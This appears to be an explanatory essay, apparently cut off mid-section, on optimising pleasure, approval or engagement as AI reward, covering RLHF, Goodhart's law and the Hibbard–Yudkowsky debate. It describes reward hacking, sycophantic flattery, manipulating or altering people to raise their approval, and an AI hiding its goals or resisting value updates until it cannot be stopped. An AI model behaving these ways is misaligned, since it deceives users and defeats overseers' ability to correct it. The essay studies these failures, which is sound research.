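# Can pleasure, approval or engagement be safely optimised as an AI's reward?

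## What are pleasure, approval and engagement signals, and what would it mean to optimise them safely?

Training changes an AI system's behaviour to increase a number called the reward signal. For systems that talk to people or choose what people see, one easy source of that number is people's reactions, such as whether they seem pleased, press a thumbs-up button or come back the next day. These reactions are proxies, which are measurable quantities that developers use in place of a target that is harder to measure. The target is usually some mix of true answers, good advice and lives that go better.

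Companies already train models on reactions of this sort. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward for an update of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart emojis that users attached to its messages. In such training, a heart counts the same whatever it was for. Whether this can be safe is partly a technical question about optimising hard for an imperfect measure, and partly a philosophical question about whether pleasure is worth having regardless of what people take pleasure in.

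Suppose a user shows an assistant a plan to leave a salaried job and start a business. The plan has a serious flaw that the user has not noticed. The assistant can answer with careful criticism that names the flaw, a bland reply that neither helps nor offends, or lavish praise. The goal is for the user to understand the plan accurately and decide well, but the training considered here bases the reward only on the user's reaction to the reply.

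### How a reward trains a policy

A policy is the rule a system learns in training for choosing its outputs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the idea with a thermostat. The reward is +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off more or less at random. Training makes the choices that led to reward more likely, and over many rounds the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold. Despite its name, the reward is only a number used to adjust the policy, and the thermostat gets nothing it could enjoy.

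In a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to possible replies to a prompt. OpenAI describes a loop in which the model writes several replies, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated replies more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Usually the rating covers the whole reply, the episode ends there, and the reply has no influence on which prompt comes next. The update therefore depends on the immediate rating and doesn't account for later events, such as the user's business failing the following year.

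### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one to human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT models. The researchers began with GPT-3, a model trained to continue text, and fine-tuned it on example replies written by contractors. Contractors then ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into comparisons between pairs of replies.

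Next comes the reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single score. Its training rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the reply the person preferred, $y_l$ the reply they rejected, and $r_\phi$ the reward model's score, where $\phi$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred; if one scores three points higher, its chance is about 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing $\phi$ so that the model assigns high probability to the choices people made.

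That formula uses only the differences between scores, so a reward model fitted this way ranks replies but has no threshold above which a reply is good. If every reply being compared flatters the user, the model will learn which flattery people liked best. It also averages over disagreement between raters, since the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

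In the last step the policy trains against the reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how such training goes wrong, give the objective in its usual form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

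Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $D is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from $D$ and replies from the policy. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the fine-tuned model from before this step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the replies the policy now gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the policy often gives replies that the reference policy hardly ever gave.

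The positive number $\beta$, which the developers set, controls the strength of the penalty for moving away from the policy's starting point (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to that point. Some work reverses the convention, such as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), where a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps raising its score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

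The objective has an exact solution, which makes the trade visible:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, but, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) observes, only relative to the probability they started with. If one reply scores one point above another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7 when the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. In practice, optimisation pressure is how far training moves the policy from its starting point in pursuit of reward. The penalty is the same for a move towards honest criticism as for an equal move towards praise, so the reward model alone determines which way the policy goes.

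### A feeling, a judgement, a behaviour

The mathematics works with any number that developers can attach to a reply, so the score doesn't have to come from contractors making careful comparisons. The numbers developers take from people's reactions measure quite different things.

A pleasure signal measures how good someone feels, through a facial expression, a mood report or perhaps a brain reading. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) trains a dialogue system on the user's emotion after each reply, scored +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. It compares each score with the scores other replies would have received. The user is simulated, so no one's actual feelings are measured during training.

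An approval signal records a favourable judgement, such as a thumbs-up or a contractor's preference between two answers. An engagement signal records behaviour, such as clicks, time spent and return visits. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues built a reward model from users' interactions with chatbots on the Chai platform and raised average conversation length by up to 70%.

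Pleasure, approval and engagement can each occur without the others. A patient may approve of a doctor's blunt diagnosis but take no pleasure in it. Someone can laugh at a cruel joke but rate it poorly if asked. A user who gets a perfect answer may be delighted and close the application, while another has a long, frustrating conversation, asking the same question five times because the replies don't answer it. The InstructGPT contractors approved of replies to prompts that other people had written, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that a contractor may interpret a prompt differently from what the user intended. In the business plan example, praise might please the user and bring them back, even if they would rate the criticism higher on a calm day.

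In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) let people chat with a range of bots and vote replies up or down, and computed about thirty other measures from the text. Positive sentiment and laughter from the user were among the measures associated with upvotes. Conversation length was not, so these data don't support assuming that people liked longer conversations more. The bots were primitive by present standards, and software inferred users' moods from their typed words, so the finding is more about how the proxies relate to one another than about how much people enjoyed the conversations.

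Meta's hearts are harder to classify. Pressing one judges a message, so it is an approval signal, but people seem to do it to express warmth. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with engagement. Users whose first-day feedback had a share of hearts ten percentage points higher had about 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation comes from ordinary use, before anyone had trained a model to get more hearts.

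### What an unqualified signal leaves out

A signal is unqualified when it ignores both the object and the origin of the pleasure or approval. The object is what the person is pleased about or approves of, such as a friend's success or a false compliment. The origin is the process that produced the reaction. The two are independent. If $m$ is the strength of someone's pleasure, $o$ its object and $h$ its origin, an unqualified signal is a function of $m$ alone, while a qualified one also depends on $o$, $h$ or both.

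A pleasure can be faulted for its object (what the person is pleased about) or its origin (what caused the pleasure). Someone who reads an accurate news report and gloats over a rival's illness takes pleasure in a bad object, but the pleasure has an ordinary origin. If a drug makes someone glad about a friend's real success, the object is fine and the origin is odd. Lavish praise for the flawed plan produces a pleasure with both faults, because the user is pleased about a soundness the plan lacks, and flattery caused the pleasure. Philosophers disagree about whether a pleasure loses value when its object is unworthy or unreal. Optimising a signal that isn't adjusted for bad objects assumes by default that it doesn't.

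A reward model doesn't escape this problem by reading the whole prompt and reply, because it is trained to predict the reaction. If careful criticism and lavish praise are equally likely to earn a thumbs-up, a well-fitted model scores them equally, even if it could in principle tell them apart. The people who supply the labels can bring in some other considerations before the model is trained. Ouyang and colleagues instructed their contractors to consider truthfulness and possible harm, which nobody asks of users who tap a heart.

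Han and colleagues encountered both omissions. Users rarely reward a refusal, so the heart model sometimes gave low scores to refusals that were appropriate. In the training data, messages containing the word "bye" were also twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users tended to give hearts when closing a conversation. Presumably many of those hearts were for the whole conversation. The reward model couldn't record that, and the trained policy learned to say goodbye even without the kind of conversation that had earned the hearts.

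In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. It also used "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who were typing gibberish. Han and colleagues suggest this may reduce long-term engagement, which they did not measure.

### Training on a signal and pursuing it

Training a system on thumbs-ups does not necessarily make thumbs-ups its goal. A reward acts on a policy from outside, by making some outputs more likely. The thermostat ends up with a rule about temperature but none about points. Similarly, a model trained on hearts can pick up a habit of saying goodbye without representing hearts at all, and this is enough to explain Meta's results.

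A system that pursued the signal as a goal would represent the thumbs-up, or whatever records it, predict which action would raise it, and choose that action even if it had never come up in training. If someone moved the thumbs-up button, this system would adjust its actions to the new location, while a system acting from habit would carry on as before.

Which of the two a given training run produces is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer from behaviour in familiar situations, where both may act alike. Wang and colleagues argue that training on shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as an object separate from the task, a step towards pursuing the score itself. Their survey fits many other groups' experiments under one hypothesis, so their claim is better read as an interpretation of the evidence than as a measurement of what any particular model pursues.

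Even without training on a signal, developers can use it to select which replies or models reach the public. Irvine and colleagues left their language model unchanged and used the reward model to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage patterns in small user trials before deciding whether to release a model.

### The standard of safety

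Optimising a signal is safe, as the term is used here, if raising the signal does not lower the target at the optimisation pressure applied, and does not work by altering or deceiving the people who give the signal.

Write $r^{*}$ for the target, the thing the designers want, as Wang and colleagues do. The first condition then requires that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^{*}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r^{*}]$$

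where $\pi$ is the policy after training on the signal and $\pi_0$ is the policy the developers would otherwise have had. The condition does not demand a perfect proxy. It also attaches to a signal at a given pressure and never to a signal as such, so the same thumbs-up data might pass with a large $\beta$ and fail with a small one.

Meta's experiment shows how the condition can be used and why it is hard to check. A light weight on hearts raised hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by about 4%; the heavy weight raised hearts by 28% and lowered the score by about 16%. If the helpfulness score were the target, both versions would fail, the light one only narrowly. But that score comes from another reward model, fitted to annotators' preferences, so this test only checks one proxy against another. And because the training budget was fixed, some of the fall may have come from putting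 less training into helpfulness, rather than from optimising for hearts itself.

The second condition is needed because a system can corrupt the evidence for the first. An assistant could win the would-be founder's approval by hiding the flaw in the plan. Or, over months of conversation, it could turn the founder into someone who wants only encouragement. The founder's approval would then be sincere, and they would say in a survey that the advice had been good. Designers often define the target through people's own judgements, so a system that changes the people can appear to have met the target.

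This condition has no sharp boundary, because a good teacher also changes what pupils approve of. The teacher does so by giving them better reasons to approve, and pupils would mostly not mind finding out how it was done. A rough test for the assistant is whether the founder would still approve after learning exactly how the assistant had obtained that approval.

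## What would a powerful AI do if it were rewarded for making people happy?

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed rewarding intelligent machines for making people happy. In 2012 he acknowledged that the idea was flawed because such a machine would change people to make them easier to satisfy. In the years between, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued about another possible flaw, that the machine would count a picture of happiness as the real thing.

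### Hibbard's proposal

The novelist Isaac Asimov imagined laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) thought any such laws would be ambiguous, and he worried about a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. Learning requires values that reinforce some behaviours and discourage others, so he wanted machines whose basic value was love for all humans.

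The plan has three stages. First, relatively simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers then hard-wire what these machines have learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforces whatever the machine did and unhappiness discourages it. Finally, the complex machines learn to predict future happiness, and these predictions also serve as values. Because it can predict future happiness, such a machine would pursue its reward signal rather than just act from habit.

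This signal rewards pleasure almost without qualification, since a happy face counts the same whatever the person is happy about. Hibbard suggested adding predictions of health and wealth. He also warned against reducing the machine's values to average human happiness, because the machine might then gain by causing the deaths of unhappy people. If three people have happiness levels of 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6, and the death of the third raises it to 8. He preferred the model of a mother who values each of her children and puts her effort where it is needed.

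In the column, Hibbard also proposed an early form of engagement reward. He thought it dangerous to build machines that want to be with us, so he suggested rewarding them when we want to be with them. He expected this to make them attract our company without forcing themselves on us.

### The argument over smiley faces

In a book chapter circulated in draft in 2006, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) criticised the plan to reward an AI for making people happy. If a superintelligence had a recogniser trained on smiling people hard-wired into it, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" The recogniser might also give a high score to a microscopic drawing of a smile. Drawings are much easier to make than happy people, so a machine with enough power would make as many as it could.

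Hibbard objected within days of seeing the draft. In the email *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would "certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. In a web page, *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he added that Yudkowsky's example was inconsistent because its machine was intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy but not to tell a smiley from a human face.

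Yudkowsky's answer was that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as someone wishes. He illustrated this with a story that he admits, in *Magical Categories*, may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. In his second email reply (2006), Yudkowsky added that someone who wanted a weather detector could have used the same photographs and labels, and been dismayed to get a tank detector.

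Some counting shows how little the labels settle. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $N = 2^{65{,}536}$ possible images. A category is a decision, for each of these images, about whether it belongs, which gives $2^N$ possible categories. If a trainer labels $k$ different images, the number of categories that agree with every label is

$$2^{N-k}$$

Any given image that the trainer didn't label belongs to exactly half of the possible categories that fit the labels. The labels alone therefore don't settle whether a molecular smiley counts as a smile. That depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some categories to others.

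Yudkowsky argued that people overlook this because they use their own values to decide what counts as a smile. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. But Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular smiley is not a smile, because he doesn't want a machine to make them. Yudkowsky calls a word like "happiness" a magical category when a designer expects a few examples of it to convey everything the designer cares about.

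New technology also produces cases that no earlier example covers. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece would not learn whether to switch off life support for a patient with severe brain damage, because nobody was on life support then.

Correcting the AI as it learns may not help either. Yudkowsky pointed out in his first email reply (2006) that an AI early in its development cannot make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers have no chance to mark them as wrong. Once it can make them, the reward from a vast number of tiny smiley faces may outweigh the trainers' frowns.

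Hibbard's charge of inconsistency fails on his own account of how such machines work. He described reinforcement learning as separating an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. Planning skill is part of the means and the recogniser is part of the motives, so an AI that plans brilliantly could know that a drawing is not a person and still receive reward for the drawing. In the 2001 plan, the hard-wired values even come from the simpler machines.

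But Yudkowsky's argument shows only that the training examples permit the bad classification, not that a real learner would adopt it. The same counting argument applies to every category, including the many that machines learn well enough for ordinary use, and half of the categories that fit the labels exclude the molecular smiley. Trainers could also add drawings to the examples and label them as wrong. That would deal with drawings, though Yudkowsky would reply that we haven't imagined most of the borderline cases. How bad the outcome is depends on the learner's bias and on how hard the machine searches for things that score well. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* treats learning values from labelled examples as a source of open problems.

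By 2006 Hibbard had given up hard-wiring. In a 2004 paper he proposed that the machine keep relearning how to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by the agreement of the humans it currently recognised. This partly addresses the worry about late correction. Yudkowsky thought the machine would have the same difficulty recognising agreement, and might build tiny speakers that played "Yes! Good job!"

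### The error Hibbard admitted

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a fault not illustrated by the smileys or the speakers. His later proposals rewarded the AI for people's long-term life satisfaction instead of their momentary expressions, but he now wrote that an AI maximising that reward would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. The error ran through his publications of 2001, 2004 and 2008, and he regarded the smiley-face argument as moot.

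Yudkowsky had come close to this at the end of *Magical Categories*. Even if the machine's idea of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly, he wrote, it would still fix people's faces into permanent smiles as soon as it had the means, and then start making copies. The machine would identify smiles correctly, but the people whose faces it had fixed might still be miserable. In Hibbard's case, the modified people really are satisfied.

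The difference can be written down. Let $F$ be a possible future and $d_F$ a person as they would be in that future. Let $u_{d_F}(F)$ be how satisfied that person would then be. A machine with an imperfect recogniser receives the reward

$$R(F) = u_{d_F}(F) + e(F)$$

where $e(F)$ is the recogniser's error. Molecular smileys exploit $e$, since they produce a high score where nobody is satisfied. Better examples and better recognisers shrink $e$, and with perfect recognition it disappears. The remaining term still depends on the future in two ways, through the person's circumstances and through what the person has become. An AI can raise it by improving the circumstances, or by turning the person into someone whom almost any circumstances would please.

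The assistant might mistake a polite grimace for delight when the would-be founder talks about the flawed business plan, and a better reader of faces would catch that mistake. But if the assistant changes the founder so that any plan delights them, the delight is real, and even a brain scan would confirm it.

Changing people may also be the easier option. Illness, bereavement and conflicts between what different people want all make lasting satisfaction hard to achieve. A single brain intervention that worked on everyone would avoid all of these obstacles. A chatbot can affect people only through what it shows them, although this too can change what they want. Someone who thinks that only satisfaction matters might deny that the altered founder has lost anything. Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that provides pleasant experiences tests this view.

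### Perverse instantiation

The best-known name for failures of this sort is "perverse instantiation", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote some human value, such as happiness, and has to turn it into a goal the machine can maximise. Perverse instantiation happens when the AI achieves that goal in a way that satisfies its wording but defeats its purpose.

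John Danaher works through Bostrom's examples in a commentary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. An AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. When the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When the programmers change the goal to making people happy, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

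The term covers both faults in Hibbard's plan. Smiling is a poor measure of happiness, since a person whose face is paralysed in a smile need not be happy. The electrodes produce the pleasure itself, so a better measure of pleasure would not rule them out.

Bostrom also answers the objection that such an intelligent machine would know what we meant. It might well know, but its goal would be to make us happy, not to do what its programmers had in mind. It might even study their intentions so that it could behave as they hoped until it was too powerful for them to stop. In that case, good behaviour during testing would be weak evidence that it was safe.

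A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, objected that a machine's trouble understanding a goal wouldn't be limited to the unwritten conditions. If it can't understand "make ten paperclips without disturbing the world", we have no more reason to think it understands "make ten paperclips". This is a fair objection to examples where programmers state the goal in words and the machine understands only part of it. It has less force against Hibbard's design, where the goal is a recogniser's output and the machine has no further words to interpret. Bostrom's argument does assume a system that has the measured quantity as its final goal and can plan around everything else, and training on a signal need not produce such a system. Danaher thinks Bostrom's argument that an AI might hide its goals significantly limits what we can claim to know.

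### The general problem: Hutter and Dewey

Hibbard described his error as an example of a problem that two other researchers had already identified. Marcus Hutter had defined AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent that no real computer could run. In his 2005 book, he discussed the possibility that AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans, might manipulate or threaten them to get it. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argues that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. Such an agent will alter anything that stands between it and the reward, including people when they are the ones who provide it.

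Dewey's alternative was a value learner. It has no fixed reward and is uncertain which of many utility functions, each a complete scoring of possible histories, is the right one. As *Value learners & wireheading*, a later online explanation, describes it, the agent looks through every history that might follow from an action and scores each by the utility functions that would be probable if that history came about. In symbols, after a history $h$ it chooses

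$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid h, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h')\, U(h')$$

where $h'$ is a possible future history and $U$ a candidate utility function. The weight $P(U \mid h')$ is how probable $U$ will look given everything that has happened by then. So a value learner unsure whether the founder wants honest criticism or encouragement has a reason to find out.

The problem is that the agent's own actions help to determine $h'$. If $P(U \mid h')$ only tracked evidence about a fixed fact, the agent could not expect to push the evidence in its favour. But if the rule treats people's future statements as settling their values, the agent can gain by getting them to state values that are easy to satisfy. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some types of agent have this incentive, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that lacks it.

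### Hibbard's repair

Hibbard developed his own solution in two steps. He first proposed, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), that an agent should score the state of the world as its model represents it, rather than its raw observations. For example, he cannot see or hear his dogs as he writes, but he believes, based on a mental model, that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Such an agent gains nothing by feeding itself false observations. It can still gain by altering people, because an accurate model would show the altered people as satisfied.

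Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, deals with that as well. The design separates learning about the world from acting in it.

1. A learning system observes people for a period that its designers choose and takes no actions of its own. Simpler companion programs, each talking to only one person, supply the conversations. From the recorded history $h_m$ the system picks the model $q$ that maximises $P(h_m \mid q)\,\varphi(q)$, where $P(h_m \mid q)$ is how well the model accounts for the record and $\varphi(q)$ is how plausible it was beforehand.

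2. A separate acting system takes over the model, which includes a model of each person, and uses it to predict the futures that its possible actions would lead to.

3. For each future, the acting system shows that future to the modelled people and asks each of them to rate it from 0 to 1. The modelled person explores the future through interactive images and sound before answering. Since the model gives a range of possible answers, the system takes their average, weighted by probability.

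4. It combines the ratings of all the people and chooses actions that lead to highly rated futures, giving less weight to those further away.

The repair lies in which version of the person does the rating. Hibbard first writes the equations with the person as they would be in the future, which gives $u_{d_F}(F)$ and brings the old error back. He then replaces that rater with $d_0$, the same person as they are now:

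$$U(F) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} f\big(u_{d_0}(F)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of people alive when the acting system starts. The function $f$ rises more steeply at low ratings than at high ones, so the system gains most by helping the people who are worst off.

Suppose the assistant can bring about either of two futures. In the first, the founder hears the criticism and fixes the plan, and both the present and the future founder rate this future 0.7. In the second, the assistant changes the founder to be delighted by any plan. The changed founder rates this future 1.0, but the present founder rates it 0.1. The original signal favours changing the founder, while the repaired signal favours giving the criticism.

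The design also prevents related ways of inflating the average. Someone who would be dead at the time of rating counts as 0, because leaving them out would reward the system for the deaths of dissatisfied people. $D$ includes only people who already exist, so the system has no reason to create new people who are easy to please.

The repaired signal is an approval signal, because people judge a future they are not yet living in. It resembles the rough test of whether the founder would still approve after learning how the assistant had obtained the approval. In ordinary RLHF too, the reward model predicts how contractors would have judged when they did the labelling, so a policy cannot raise its score during training by changing the contractors. But the reward model scores only a reply, whereas Hibbard's modelled people judge the consequences.

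### What the repair assumes

The scheme depends on the modelled people answering as the real ones would. Hibbard acknowledges that no computer in this universe could evaluate his equations exactly, so any real system would use approximations. Wherever a modelled founder is more easily pleased than the real one, the error term $e(F)$ reappears, and a system that searches widely will tend to find those cases. Yudkowsky's question applies here too, because the model learns from ordinary conversations but has to predict how people would judge futures unlike anything discussed in them.

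The modelled people must also be able to see what is wrong with a future. Hibbard concedes that looking at a future is less accurate than living in it, but thinks that people in aggregate would rate catastrophes low. That is plausible, but a slow change of character is harder to spot because each viewing covers only a short stretch at the end of a history. If years of gentle encouragement changed someone, each viewing might show only a contented person having a pleasant conversation, whereas brain surgery would show up in the ratings for the moment when it happened.

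Adding up the ratings assumes that one person's 0.6 is comparable to another's, and Hibbard defends this as a version of one person, one vote. He acknowledges that this means trusting majorities, and mentions that slavery persisted for most of a century under the constitution that made the United States a democracy. He also calls the design very intrusive because it needs a detailed model of everyone, and he would want people to consent to that in exchange for having their values counted.

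The hardest assumption concerns how people's values change over time. If the raters never changed, the system would keep serving today's values after people had outgrown them, which Hibbard compares to running the present world on the prejudices of past centuries. He therefore has the system relearn people's values periodically. Between updates, it still has no incentive to make people easier to please, because it scores every future by their present values. But its actions may change those values anyway, and the next update will adopt the changed values as the standard.

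A system that foresees an update may also have a reason to resist it, since the new ratings could steer it away from what it now values. Hibbard proposes making the update part of the system's definition, so that it happens whether or not the system's current values favour it. The system would then update when due, but this does not by itself stop it from influencing beforehand what people will value at the time of the update.

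## When does optimising an imperfect measure help, and when does it do harm?

The machines that Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about are powerful enough to find the cases where their reward signal is most wrong. Ordinary training moves a policy only a limited distance from where it started. Optimising an imperfect measure moderately often helps, and the harm tends to come from optimising it further.

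This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, trace it to his 1975 remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the version most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." We can't tell from either version whether optimising the measure merely stops helping or does harm, and a developer deciding how hard to train on thumbs-up ratings needs to know which.

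Some disappointment is unavoidable when choosing by score, because picking the highest-scoring option favours options whose scores are too high, even when the scoring is right on average. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) calls the combination of this bias and Goodhart's law "Goodhart's curse". Suppose two replies are equally good, and a separate coin flip adds a point to each score or takes one away. The higher score is a point too high unless both flips lower the scores, so on average the winner looks half a point better than it is. Choosing it still leaves nobody worse off, because the replies are equally good. Optimising the score does harm when high scores pick out replies that are worse than the ones the system would otherwise have given.

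### A worked example

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. It has three possible outputs, each with a true quality and a spurious score, which stands for anything that raises the reward without making the output better. Gans does not say what the outputs are. In the table they stand for the assistant's three possible replies to the business plan, but only as an illustration, since nobody has measured such replies.

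| Reply | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful criticism | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Bland reply | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Lavish praise | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times the spurious score. It looks like a good proxy because its correlation with quality is about 0.88 across the untrained model's replies. The one bad mistake is that lavish praise gets a slightly higher reward than criticism, but the untrained model almost never gives such praise.

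The exact solution to KL-penalised training multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reply's reward minus the criticism's, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the criticism therefore keeps its weight of 0.49. At $\beta = 0.05$, the bland reply gets $0.49 \times e^{-2.8} \approx 0.030$ and the praise gets $0.02 \times e^{0.4} \approx 0.030$. After rescaling, the assistant criticises 89% of the time and average quality is 0.857. Gans works out the starting point and the limit, and the same formula gives the rows between them.

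| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Criticism | Bland | Praise | Average reward | Average quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| Limit as $\beta \to 0$ | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

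Average quality peaks at about 0.862, near $\beta = 0.035$. As $\beta$ falls to that value, training mostly replaces bland replies with criticism, because the reward gap between them is large (0.14). The gap between praise and criticism is only 0.02, so it hardly matters until $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.005$, this smaller gap multiplies the odds of praise over criticism by about 55, which outweighs praise's starting disadvantage of about 25 to 1.

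Between $\beta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.005$, the average reward rises by 0.02 while average quality falls by 0.30. A developer watching only the reward would miss this decline, because the reward rises steadily down the table.

A general rule lies behind the turn. If $q$ is quality and $r$ is reward, differentiating the exact solution gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(q, r)$$

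A little more optimisation therefore helps exactly as long as quality and reward are positively correlated across the policy's current replies. The correlation of 0.88 was measured on the untrained model's replies. By $\beta = 0.035$ the policy gives almost no bland replies. Those that remain are mainly criticism or praise, and the reward is higher for the worse of the two.

The outcome is also very sensitive to small changes at the top of the ranking. If the praise had a spurious score of 0.9 instead of 1.0, its reward would be 0.60, just below the criticism's, and quality would rise towards 0.9 however hard anyone optimised. That change affects only one in fifty of the untrained model's replies, so a test on its typical replies could easily miss the difference between a proxy that is safe at any level of optimisation and one that eventually selects the worst reply.

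In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and colleagues gave this kind of failure a formal definition. As Wang and colleagues state it, reward hacking is optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that strictly lowers expected performance under the true reward. For a move from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ this means

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\tilde r] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r^{*}] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^{*}]$$

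where $\tilde r$ is the proxy and $r^{*}$ the true reward. Going from $\beta = 0.05$ to $\beta = 0.01$ in the example counts as reward hacking, since reward goes up and quality goes down. Yet average quality at $\beta = 0.01$ is 0.784, still better than the untrained model's 0.743. Training falls below the untrained model only when $\beta$ is less than about 0.0083. Some reward hacking can therefore happen while the first condition for safe optimisation, that raising the signal must not lower the target, still holds against the alternative of not training at all.

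### Overoptimisation in trained models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI looked for this rise and fall in real language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Using human judges would have meant collecting new judgements at every stage of training, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models on the gold model's comparisons between replies, then optimised against these trained models while tracking the gold score. They optimised both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates several replies and keeps the one the trained reward model scores highest.

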